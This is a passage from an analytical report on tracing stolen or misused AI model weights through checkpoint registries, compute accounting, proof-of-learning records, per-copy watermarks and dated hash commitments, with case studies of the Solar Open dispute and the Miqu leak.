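A fuller registry would mainly help when the suspect developer now controls all the evidence. If police find a weights file and ask a company whether it made the file, the company chooses which checkpoints to compare. It might overlook an old one or leave out an embarrassing one. If the company had deposited a hash and fingerprint of each checkpoint with an outside body when it saved the checkpoint, an examiner could run the comparison without relying on the company's memory or honesty.

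When a search of the registry finds no match, suspicion shifts towards companies with poor coverage. An innocent developer could therefore protect itself by depositing a nearly complete set of checkpoint records.

A registry would also make searches faster. An investigator with a stolen file may now have to approach developers one at a time, and each request reveals something about the case. A registry could check the file against every deposit at once. A registry would not have helped Hugging Face in July, because the company had only a log of commands and no file to compare.

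Some institutions could do part of this work. The Paypers reports that New York has launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently. The centre could collect reference answers while it has access to a model for safety tests, but it would need the developer's permission or a change in the law to keep the answers for criminal investigations.

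### Objections

A registry should not store closed models' weights centrally, because the store would be an obvious target for thieves. Hashes, fingerprints and reference answers are much less dangerous, but they also need protection. An offender with access to the fingerprints could keep altering a stolen model until it no longer matched. The registry could let only approved examiners run searches and log each search. In a trial, the defence's expert would have to be an approved examiner, or the accused could not challenge the result.

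Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to recording parentage than to depositing hashes. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, although a competitor might infer from a sudden run of deposits that a release is near. A list of teacher models and training datasets could reveal how a developer gets its results. Lawmakers have partly accepted this concern. The AI Act protects trade secrets in the public list, and New York lets developers redact their reports to protect trade secrets or security if they keep the redacted details for five years. A forensic registry could likewise keep parentage sealed until a particular case requires it.

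The amount of work depends mostly on how many checkpoints need reference answers. Hashing a file takes little compute, but DistDNA's method would need about 171,000 answers for the 267 checkpoints that Ai2 released of one small model. A sensible rule would be to require a hash and fingerprint for every checkpoint a developer keeps, and reference answers only for those that people or agents use.

A registry would also add to the duties developers already have. New York gives them 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, while Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027. Mondaq describes New York's law as in tension with the Trump administration's preference for one federal law over many state ones. Separate state registries would add cost and split the collection, so a national or international registry makes more sense.

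Compulsory filing could harm open development. A student who publishes 20 experimental fine-tunes in a month may stop if each one needs a form, while someone building a model for fraud will ignore the rule. Large hosting platforms would be a better place to put the duty. They already have the files, so they could calculate a fingerprint at upload and keep it if the publisher later deletes the model. This would require no effort from publishers, but it would miss models shared privately.

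Even a well-designed registry could make courts too confident when a search finds no match, because a dishonest developer can leave a checkpoint out. New York can charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in its registration, but officials first have to find out that the information is false. They cannot tell from the entries alone whether a developer has trained other models, so they would need separate evidence of how much training it has done.

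## Compute reports and training records as a test of completeness

A developer can leave a checkpoint out of a registry, but training it still uses computing power. If the developer also has to report how much computing power it had and how much each declared model used, officials can check whether the declared models account for the total.

A compute report can show that a list of models may be incomplete. Investigators would then lower their estimate of the list's coverage, which makes a negative match weaker evidence that the developer was not involved. Investigators cannot match the report itself against a text or a weights file, because a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) could have produced many different models, each with its own weights and way of writing.

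### Adding up the operations

The amount of computation that a group of chips can perform in a given period is

capacity = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and runs them at 40% utilisation for 90 days. The chips would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. If the developer declares one training run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that period, about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the total, is unexplained.

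By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes it, and computing the corrections to the weights takes about four more operations per weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train on about 14 trillion tokens. The developer could therefore have used the remainder to train a second large model from random starting weights without declaring it.

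But the remainder depends heavily on utilisation. At 32%, the capacity falls to 2.5 × 10²⁵ and the remainder is zero. At 45%, the remainder grows to 10²⁵. Officials who have counted every chip but must guess the utilisation can't tell whether a model is missing, so they would also need measurements from the machines.

Published figures for one model show how large the uncertainty can be. According to its Hugging Face page, Upstage's *Solar Open 2 250B* was pre-trained on about 12 trillion tokens, and its training took 2 million GPU-hours on Nvidia B200 chips. The model uses 15 billion of its weights for each token, so the rule of thumb gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A B200 has a peak speed of roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation, 2 million GPU-hours would provide 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times as much.

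The hours are not evidence that Upstage trained five other models. They may include later stages of training or failed runs. Models that use only some of their weights at a time also tend to run less efficiently, and the rule of thumb leaves out some of the work of processing long texts. An auditor would need a breakdown of the hours to know how much each of these contributed.

### Which omissions would show up

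Fine-tuning takes little compute by comparison. Training a 70-billion-weight model on a billion more tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.0014% of the capacity in the example. One server with eight of the example's chips could do this in a day and a half. A 5% error in the estimate of total capacity could hide about 3,700 such derivatives.

Some checkpoints take almost no extra computation to produce, such as intermediate checkpoints from a run the developer has already declared, and merged or quantized models. The table compares these cases, using the example's capacity of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

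| Undeclared item | Extra computation | Share of capacity | Would the accounts expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New 70-billion-weight model, 14 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 19% | Probably, if officials know the utilisation well |
| Same model, 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²³ | 1.4% | Only with very accurate records |
| Fine-tune on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.0014% | No |
| Intermediate checkpoint of a declared run | Almost none | About 0% | No |
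| Merged or quantized version | Very little | About 0% | No |
| Stolen copy running elsewhere | None on the developer's machines | 0% | No |

Compute accounts are best at revealing that a whole model family is missing from a developer's registry. This is useful because a model trained from its own random starting weights would not match any listed checkpoint in a test of weights. An undeclared fine-tune would not show up in the accounts, but the weight test would probably link it to its parent if the parent was listed. Neither method helps with an intermediate checkpoint from an undeclared run too small to notice.

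Even a large gap can have an innocent explanation. Developers run many experiments before they commit to a large model. They also use the same chips for inference (running finished models for customers) and may rent spare machines to other companies. Suppose nine in ten developers that hide a large model would show a gap of this size, and six in ten honest ones would too. The gap would then be only 1.5 times as likely for a developer hiding a model as for an honest one. That would justify asking for job records, but not accusing the developer.

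The developer may also have rented machines, so it may have been able to train more than its own chips would allow. If its declared models required more computation than its declared chips could provide, some machines are missing from its reports. Officials should ask where those machines were, because undeclared models may have run on them too.

Compute records can sometimes rule a developer out. Suppose police find a model that has 400 billion weights and uses all of them for each token. If other evidence shows that it was trained on at least 15 trillion tokens, the training took at least about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the example's developer could have performed in 90 days. That developer didn't train the whole model on those machines in that period, but it could have rented other machines, started earlier or built on someone else's weights. Investigators can easily read the number of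 weights from the file but usually not the number of tokens, so the calculation will rarely be this simple.

### What developers have to report

The United States came close to collecting much of this information. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, proposed quarterly reports from developers of advanced models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. The reports would cover each quarter's activities and plans for the following six months (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal followed an executive order by President Biden that required information on current and planned training, safety tests, and who owned and possessed a model's weights. The order also required owners of clusters to disclose the clusters' location and total computing power.

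A record of who possessed the weights would have been especially useful to investigators because it could show that a partner held a legitimate copy. But BIS would have kept the reports confidential, so a victim such as Hugging Face could not have searched them.

Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the reporting thresholds as more than 10²⁶ operations for a model, and at least 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster with fast connections between its machines. The developer in the example would have been below both, because its declared run used a quarter of the model threshold's operations and its 10,000 chips had a tenth of the cluster threshold's speed.

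BIS had already collected some information through a mandatory survey of companies in January 2024, but the regular reports appear never to have started. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists the rule as still on the agency's spring 2025 agenda, at the final-rule stage, but an agenda only states plans and puts no duty on developers.

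The EU's threshold is lower. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ total FLOP, so the example's declared run would qualify. The provider must then notify the European Commission, as described in the previous section. But the threshold applies only to a model's training, and the Act does not require companies to account for everything their chips did. Officials therefore lack the total capacity figure they would need to subtract the declared runs from.

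The Commission's 2025 guidelines also leave most derivatives with no documentation beyond the original provider's. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 5 trillion more tokens, or 5,000 times as many as the billion-token fine-tune used. This sensibly spares small companies from rules meant for large developers, but it means that a criminal's fine-tune would be missing from the records even if the criminal followed these rules.

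Cloud companies could help with rented machines, since they know which customers rented large clusters and for how long. The BIS proposal would have covered their clusters, but information on a cluster's location and speed doesn't show what each customer trained on it. The spring 2025 agenda also included a separate rule, still at the proposal stage, on the security of cloud computing products and services.

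Existing American export controls can also affect such companies. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* explains that a supplier may need a licence if it knows a customer will use its chips to train AI models. This may give suppliers a reason to ask questions, but it does not create a general duty to report training runs. The EU's AI Act likewise places its documentation duties on model providers, not on the companies that rent them machines.

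### Proving how a checkpoint came about

A compute total can't show which checkpoint a run produced, so investigators need a record of the training itself. Jia and colleagues proposed one in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), partly to help settle disputes over who trained a model. The record relies on random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. These choices affect the weights at every step, so someone with only the finished model would have trouble inventing a believable history for it.

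The procedure works as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at intervals and records the data and settings it used between them.
2. A checker chooses an interval and loads the checkpoint from its start.
3. The checker repeats that part of the training with the recorded data and settings.
4. The checker compares the result with the next saved checkpoint.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the formal condition. If θᵢ is a saved checkpoint, x̂ᵢ is the data used after it and g is the training rule, every interval of a valid record must satisfy

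d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, x̂ᵢ)) ≤ ε,

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and ε is the largest distance the checker will accept. Some tolerance is necessary because different chips and software round numbers slightly differently, and these differences build up over many steps.

A valid record, unlike the independence test, can help show which of two related models came first. If one developer can show a continuous path from random starting weights to its checkpoint, and the rival's record begins with the finished weights, the first developer almost certainly has the original. The record is more convincing if the developer deposited a hash of it with an outside body before the dispute.

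The compute needed for checking depends on how much of the training the checker repeats. Suppose a developer divides a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP into 1,000 equal intervals. Repeating ten of them takes 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a week on 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example. If the records for 5% of the intervals are false, ten random checks have a 40% chance of including at least one. A 95% chance requires 59 checks, which use about 6% of the compute of the original training.

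Storing checkpoints is also expensive. To resume training from one, the checker needs both the weights and the running averages that most training methods keep for each weight. For a 70-billion-weight model, this comes to about a terabyte per checkpoint, or a petabyte for 1,000 checkpoints. The developer must also keep the training data and let the checker use it, which it may refuse to do for commercial or legal reasons.

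*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints can fall within the tolerance ε of the expected one. The distance reduces billions of weight differences to a single number, so a small distance does not prove that the checker has reproduced the original weights. A smaller ε would exclude more forgeries, but rounding might then cause honest records to fail.

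A valid record can also list the wrong data. According to *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, someone can sometimes replace the original training examples with different ones that produce almost the same changes in the weights. The record still passes, although the developer never trained on the listed examples. This matters in disputes over distillation, because the accused company would have a reason to leave the teacher model's outputs out of its record.

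*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites a 2023 finding by Fang and colleagues of "systemic vulnerabilities of proof-of-learning". A full solution apparently depends on a better understanding of how training works. The survey also lists applying the method to large models as an open problem. Proof-of-learning is therefore better treated as useful evidence than as mathematical proof.

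*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to make such records harder to fake. The developer provides a "training transcript" containing the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints. It commits to a random seed in advance so that it can't later search for a convenient order of the examples. Because a model temporarily predicts recent training examples especially well, the checker also tests whether a checkpoint does better than expected on the text listed just before it in the transcript.

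This second check doesn't require repeating the training. Choi and colleagues report that their methods caught all the attacks then known in the Proof-of-Learning literature. But later attackers can design forgeries with these checks in mind, and a small amount of missing data would be hard to notice.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method meant to remove the need for a tolerance. The developer records how it rounded certain numbers so that the checker can round them the same way. The method reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. The largest model tested, GPT-2, had only 117 million weights, so the method's overhead for a current frontier model is unknown.

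### Finding runs that nobody declared

All these methods test a record that the developer chooses to show. A developer could provide a perfect transcript of one model and say nothing about another. Training also branches, as it did for Ai2's Olmo 3, so an accurate transcript of a released model may leave out candidates that the developer tested and rejected.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) addresses this problem by proposing a way to monitor large training runs. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. Inspectors could later choose some of the chips and ask the developer for a transcript that explains each snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly assemble many unmonitored ones.

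The snapshots let inspectors sample what the chips actually did instead of auditing only the declared models. If an undeclared run used a fifth of the computing time in the example, 20 snapshots from random chips at random moments would have about a 99% chance of catching it. A fine-tune on a billion tokens would be much harder to find. Inspectors would need about 220,000 snapshots for a 95% chance of catching it, and they would have to be able to tell its snapshots from those of the model it was tuned from.

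Shavit's system would give investigators more than a gap in the records, because an unexplained snapshot comes from an actual set of weights. If the snapshot was detailed enough, they could compare it with a suspect file. The main obstacle is that the system needs cooperation from chipmakers, governments and developers, and protection against tampering by the machines' owners. Older chips without the software would also remain in use for years.

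### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

In January 2026, the Korean company Upstage had to show publicly that it had trained its model Solar Open 100B itself. The model was its entry in a five-team government competition to develop Korean AI models "from scratch", and the first round of eliminations was two weeks away. KoreaTechDesk reports that the Ministry of Science and ICT would judge originality by evidence such as random starting weights and a traceable training history.

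On January 1, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). His main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. These parameters, the scaling factors of the normalization layers discussed earlier, can look similar in models with no common origin.

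Two independent lists of such factors would have a similarity of about 0.968 if their values varied by around 18% of the average. Ko's figure was therefore weak evidence of copying without a comparison between Solar Open and unrelated models.

Upstage replied the next day. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that the company repeated the comparison using the Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before measuring similarity. Upstage said the patterns in the two models did not match on that measure. This was a good answer to Ko's argument, and outsiders could check it because both companies had published their weights.

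Another of Upstage's arguments was weaker. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said that the disputed LayerNorm parameters made up only about 0.0004% of the model (roughly 400,000 of its 102 billion weights). According to Digital Today, he also claimed that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. The small size of the LayerNorm layers doesn't show this. Someone would have to compare the remaining weights with those of other models to find out whether Upstage had copied them.

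Kim also rejected a claim about the tokenizer, saying that Solar Open's vocabulary of 196,000 entries shared only about 80,000, or 41%, with the other model's, whereas tokenizers from the same family usually overlap by more than 70%. The overlap is 53% when measured against the other model's vocabulary of about 150,000, but a tokenizer is poor evidence about weights whichever percentage is used.

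At a meeting in Seoul on January 2, Kim showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 watched online. KoreaTechDesk describes curves showing the model's loss (its prediction error) gradually falling and its scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rising. Kim said the training had taken three months and compared the records to a parent's diary.

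A model trained from random weights would be expected to start with a high loss. A copy of GLM-4.5-Air would normally have started with a much lower loss, because it could already predict text. However, a loss curve shown on a screen could come from any training run. The checkpoints were potentially much better evidence, because an expert could test whether the early ones shared an origin with the released model and whether they had any connection with GLM. An expert could also have repeated an interval of the training, as in Proof-of-Learning. The press accounts describe a presentation of the records and discussion with experts, but they do not describe anyone repeating part of the training.

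Ko had meanwhile deleted his report. In a later post he acknowledged that similar structures and training code would produce similar patterns in the models' token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens). But he now claimed that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code. Upstage answered that developers such as Zhipu do not publish their training code, so it could not have copied GLM's. It acknowledged that its code for running the model included parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase, and it corrected the licence notice.

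Ko then apologised. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* quotes him as accepting that similar layer values alone could not establish shared weights. It dates the apology to January 2, while Asia Business Daily gives January 3. Ko also said he had gone public before completing further checks because of the model's national importance.

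The apology settled the public dispute, but the ministry still had to decide whether the model qualified. *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that ten outside specialists examined the teams' technical reports and training logs. On January 15 the ministry announced that Upstage had advanced to the next round. This gives some independent support to Upstage's account, since the specialists had access to records that the public did not. However, the ministry did not publish the companies' individual scores, so it is hard to know how thoroughly the panel checked where Solar Open's weights came from.

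The same evaluation eliminated Naver Cloud because its model used ready-made encoders, the parts that convert images, video or sound into numbers. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* traces the vision encoder to Alibaba's Qwen. Naver had mentioned the encoders in its own technical report, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), and the ministry objected that the company had used their weights unchanged. The developer's own documentation established the link to another company's weights, which compute totals would have been unlikely to reveal because an encoder is usually small compared with the rest of the model.

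For the second round, the ministry planned more detailed rules on what counts as "from scratch". Upstage passed that round too and was one of three teams selected on August 18 to continue (Asia Business Daily, 2026).

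## Checkpoint inventories and the tracing of individual copies

Upstage answered its accuser partly with early checkpoints and training logs it had kept. Developers need the same kind of records to recognise their own model in a seized file and to work out which of several copies a thief took. A checkpoint inventory collects these records.

### What an inventory should record

| Entry for each checkpoint | Use in an investigation |
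|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Recognise an exact copy |
| Parent, or parents for a merged model | Follow a match up or down the lineage |
| Training run and step | Date the checkpoint and notice gaps |
| Stored fingerprint | Compare an altered file or a running service |
| Every copy and its location | Narrow down where a thief could have found it |
| People and programs with access | List possible sources of a leak |
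| Transfers, with sender, recipient and time | Follow a copy out of the company |
| Deletion, with the method and evidence | Rule out copies that no longer existed |

A checkpoint file from a training run usually contains more than weights. It may include the optimizer state (the running averages that a developer needs to resume training) and notes on who made it. Removing this extra data changes the file's hash, so *PDE-OBS* (2026), a benchmark for models of physical systems, links the hash of each original checkpoint to the hash of its published version. A developer's inventory needs the same links, because a thief might take either file.

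Software can record a checkpoint's parent automatically, so nobody has to remember to write it down. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a system in which the training program must look up the exact source checkpoint before it can continue from it.

Copies are harder to track, because even an ordinary training run can send the weights to many machines. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained on computers around the world. Each machine that generated answers for training downloaded the current checkpoint, calculated its SHA-256 hash and compared it with a reference hash. These checks were meant to catch corrupted weights, but a log of them would also record which machine had which checkpoint and when.

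A deletion record can only cover the copies the developer knows about. If the developer encrypts each copy with a separate key, destroying the key makes that copy unreadable wherever it is. However, a version that somebody has already decrypted remains readable.

### How many checkpoints one run yields

A checkpoint inventory can be long even for one training run. For each model in Pythia, its suite of public models, EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints: the random starting weights, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. *PolyPythias* (2025) extends the suite with new random seeds at five model sizes and reports almost 7,000 checkpoints.

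Other developers save at different intervals. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), the public checkpoints of SmolLM3 are 40,000 steps apart, or about 94 billion tokens. The model Amber has 360 checkpoints, labeled from 0 to 359 rather than by training step.

A note that gives only a model name and a step could refer to either of two Pythia training runs. *Pythia* (2023) explains that EleutherAI retrained the whole suite with slightly different settings after releasing a first version, and also renamed the models.

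*Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how models develop during training, found a more serious fault in a widely copied version of Pythia-2.8B, where checkpoints with different labels had identical weights. The study's software detected this by hashing the weights of every checkpoint and requiring all the hashes within a run to differ. A user had separately reported the same problem for steps 0 to 6,300. The files loaded normally and had the right size, so simpler checks would have missed the problem. If a stolen file matched one of these checkpoints, investigators who trusted the label could get the date of the theft wrong.

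Training logs can have gaps too. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the public log for Pythia-410M joins two runs at step 35,000, that the two smallest models have no public log, and that the Pythia-1B series has a defective checkpoint. Far fewer people look for mistakes in a private inventory than in Pythia, which researchers have studied closely for years.

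### Which checkpoints to keep

Checkpoint records take up far less storage than the weights themselves. The hashes of 7,000 checkpoints take up 224 kilobytes. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, 154 checkpoints would take up about 308 terabytes, not counting the optimizer state.

In the recurrent-depth project, each checkpoint that the researchers promote for further use gets a permanent hash record. The software marks some exploratory runs as disposable and must delete their checkpoints after measuring them. This saves space, but a forensic inventory should also list each disposable checkpoint, because someone could have copied it before the software deleted it.

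A hash alone is of little use once the file is gone. *DANTE* (2026), a project that analyses data from the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, recorded the hash of a program file but didn't keep the file, and an audit could not establish that the surviving version was the same. The researchers reran the analysis with the surviving version and got the same results, but they acknowledge that this doesn't reconstruct the missing file. For a large model, the equivalent of rerunning the analysis would be to repeat the training.

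A stored fingerprint can replace deleted weights for some purposes. With DistDNA's 640 answers per checkpoint, an investigator could test a running service years after the developer had deleted the model, but could not ask the deleted model anything new. Hu and colleagues collected their reference answers to fixed prompts at temperatures and top-p values between 0.7 and 1.0. If the suspect service uses very different settings, or its operator has learned to recognise the prompts, nobody can collect better references. Developers should at least store the answers themselves, not just the numbers an encoder computed from them, so that later investigators can use a better encoder.

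Weight tests lose more when a registry doesn't keep the full weights. SELF's 4,096 numbers can indicate a model's family, but they gave the same distance for two different derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B. The independence test needs the actual weights. As a compromise, a registry could keep one complete layer of each checkpoint. In a model with 80 similar layers, this takes up a little over 1% of the space and still allows the test on that layer. Someone would have to check how well a single layer distinguishes neighbouring checkpoints.

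A sensible policy would keep full weights for every checkpoint that customers, partners or agents have used, and for every point where training branched. For other checkpoints, a hash, a behavioural fingerprint and the weights of one layer would probably be enough. A developer should also stop all deletions in a model family as soon as it learns of a possible theft or misuse.

### Telling one copy from another

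Exact copies of a checkpoint have the same hash and behave the same way, so investigators have to use access and transfer logs to tell them apart. Suppose a developer has 40 copies of a checkpoint and finds the file online on March 10. If the logs show that only six copies left its network before that date, investigators can start with those six. The logs are less helpful if the thief used a legitimate account, and they usually don't cover what happens after the file reaches another company.

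The developer can also make each recipient's copy slightly different. Changing a single bit would give each copy its own hash, but quantization or fine-tuning would destroy that distinction, so a useful mark has to survive such changes.

A mark needs at least 14 bits to distinguish 10,000 copies, if investigators can read every bit correctly. Each added bit doubles the number of possible marks, so 13 bits give 2¹³ = 8,192 marks and 14 bits give 2¹⁴ = 16,384.

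A 14-bit mark can label 16,384 copies, but identifying a copy reliably often takes more than 14 bits. If each bit independently has a 10% chance of damage, the mark survives intact only 23% of the time. Writing each bit nine times and taking a majority vote raises this to about 99%, but requires 126 bits. Some schemes need extra bits even without damage. *Synchronization-Free Algebraic Fingerprints for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a mark in a model's text in which each bit read rules out about half the remaining identities. With n + λ independent bits, the probability of failing to identify an n-bit mark is below 2^−λ. Identifying a 14-bit mark with a failure rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes 24 bits.

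### Recipients who compare copies

Two recipients who compare their copies can see where the weights or answers differ, and so where the marks may be. They can then remove the marks or blend the copies.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, present a defence that uses question-and-answer pairs. The developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to certain ordinary-looking prompts. To choose an answer, the method ranks the possible next tokens by probability, sets aside the most likely ones that together make up 80%, and picks one of the next three. The answer is then plausible but uncommon, with an average probability of 1.4% before the marking. (Nasery and colleagues call the pairs fingerprints, but since the developer adds them on purpose, they work as watermarks.)

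They put 24,576 such pairs into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of performance. When they inserted 8,192 pairs and then fine-tuned the model on other data, over 60% survived. A mark can still identify a model after losses of this size because, by their bound on false matches, an unrelated model would give 60 or more of 100 secret answers less than once in a million tests.

To resist collusion, the developer gives each pair of a question and a marked answer to a random selection of copies, so that any two copies share some pairs. The developer then asks a suspect service all the questions. For each marked answer the service returns, every copy that has that pair gets a point, and the copy with the most points is the likely source.

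Nasery and colleagues simulated 2,048 copies and gave each pair a 24.3% chance of going into any one copy. Three recipients pooled their copies and tried to avoid detection, for example by refusing to answer whenever the copies disagreed. With about 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 per copy, the method almost always identified at least one of the three.

This works because the three copies would have about 29 pairs in common (2,048 × 0.243³). Their answers to those questions agree, so the colluders have no warning that they are revealing a mark. Each colluder's copy gets 29 points, while an innocent recipient's copy would be expected to have only about seven of those pairs. The method is not guaranteed to find every colluder.

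The defence needs many more pairs as the number of colluders, K, rises. In Nasery and colleagues' worst-case formula, the number of pairs grows with 2ᴷKᴷ⁺¹, so going from two colluders to three multiplies it by about 20. Nasery and colleagues expect groups to stay small because running K copies for every question takes K times as much compute. But colluders could avoid that extra compute by averaging their copies into a single model. Nasery and colleagues discuss such merging separately and leave combinations of collusion and fine-tuning to future work.

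*BlackCATT* (2026) compared its own method with ordinary separate marks on image classifiers. The two identified a lone leaker about equally well, but the ordinary marks failed when recipients averaged their copies. The paper also warns that a participant may leak a copy from an earlier training round, when the marks are weaker.

Marking copies of a model can reduce their accuracy. *ZK-Trace* (September 2026) marked copies of small models, including some that detect interference with satellite navigation. With 40 copies in circulation, the method identified the right source in all 400 trials with one leaker, but the marked copies lost about 4.5 percentage points of accuracy. A version designed to resist three colluders instead of two lost 4.8 points on the navigation data and 6.1 on a standard set of images. Few developers of commercial language models would accept a loss that large, so Nasery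 and colleagues' results are more encouraging for them.

Adding a mark by training also means training every copy separately. In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose a mark that uses a different key for each user and needs no further training. They report that it withstood fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and collusion in tests on three models.

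ZK-Trace adds a tracing mark only when it sends out a copy of the model, so the developer's master copy has none. This is a sensible way to protect accuracy, but a thief who takes the master gets an unmarked file. Storage and access logs would then be the main evidence.

### The Miqu leak

On about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on the forum 4chan the same day. People noticed that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". He also said that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2. If he is right, this settles which model was derived from the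 other, which the independence test left open.

In this statement, Mensch did not say what kind of watermark the model had, whether each customer's was different, or whether it had helped Mistral find the source. Mistral had given the model to "a few selected customers", so access records or a confession might have been enough to identify the leaker. Miqu is therefore not a known case of a watermark identifying a leaker.

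Even a perfect mark would have identified only the customer. The leaker could have been an employee, a contractor or an intruder on the customer's network, and determining which would require the customer's own records. In his comment on the Hugging Face page, Mensch suggested that the poster "might consider attribution" but did not ask for the file to be removed.

The customer could also suspect the developer, which knows every mark and could leak a marked copy itself. The developer could guard against this by having an outside body apply the marks and hold the keys.

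### When the developer answers "not ours"

If police ask a developer whether a harmful model is one of its own, the developer has an obvious interest in saying no. The earlier formula for a negative match assumed that whoever ran the search would report what they found. Let h be the probability that a developer would report a match with its own checkpoint. If innocent developers always answer "not ours", the likelihood ratio for that answer becomes

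LR = 1 − Csh,

where C is the inventory's coverage and s is the test's sensitivity.

With C and s both at 0.95 and a fully honest developer, "not ours" lowers a 50% probability to 9%. If h is only 0.6, the probability falls only to 31%, about the same as when an honest developer's inventory covers just 57% of the likely sources. A developer that accuses a rival of theft has an interest in finding a match, so its searches need checking too.

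### Dated hash commitments

A developer can prove that it did not rewrite its inventory after a dispute began, without showing the inventory to anyone beforehand. It could do so as follows:

1. When it saves a checkpoint, the developer writes a record with the hash of the weights, the parent, the training step and the date. It adds a long random number r, so that outsiders can't find out what the record contains by guessing.
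2. It computes a commitment c = H(record, r), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256.
3. It adds the commitment to a numbered list. Each entry i also includes the hash of the one before: eᵢ = H(i, cᵢ, eᵢ₋₁).
4. Every day it sends the latest value of e to an outside body, which publishes it with the date.
5. In a dispute, the developer hands over the record and r. An examiner recomputes the hashes and checks that they lead to the published value.

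Changing one character of an old record, or inserting a new record among the old ones, would make the hashes disagree with the published value. If they match, the examiner knows that the record existed by the date of publication. Because the entries are numbered, the examiner also knows how many there are, so the developer can't claim that entry 87 never existed, although it can refuse to open it.

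None of this shows that the inventory is complete. The developer may have left out a checkpoint when it was made, or kept a second inventory for a secret project. It may also have entered false information in a record from the start, such as the wrong parent checkpoint.

### Checking the answer from outside

An outside auditor can look for omissions by picking files from storage and checking whether they appear in the inventory. Starting from the inventory and checking that each listed checkpoint exists in storage would not reveal unlisted ones. If 2% of the stored checkpoints are missing from the inventory, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if a developer with 7,000 checkpoints has hidden just one, the same sample has only a 2% chance of finding it, and no chance if the file is on a machine the auditor doesn't know about. Audits are therefore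 better at detecting careless record-keeping than at finding a single deliberate omission.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The second corresponds to "reasonable assurance" in financial auditing, which gives more confidence than a limited review. A limited review would hardly be enough for a criminal case that depends on a company's claim that the misused model was not its own.

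In a sealed comparison, a third party receives the suspect file and the developer's checkpoints, runs the tests on a secure machine and reports only the results. The developer doesn't have to show its weights to a rival or the police, and it can't suppress a match. This brings h in the formula close to 1 but doesn't improve C, because the developer still chooses which checkpoints to send. The third party can at least hash each file and check the hashes against the dated commitments, which would expose a substitute or a missing entry.

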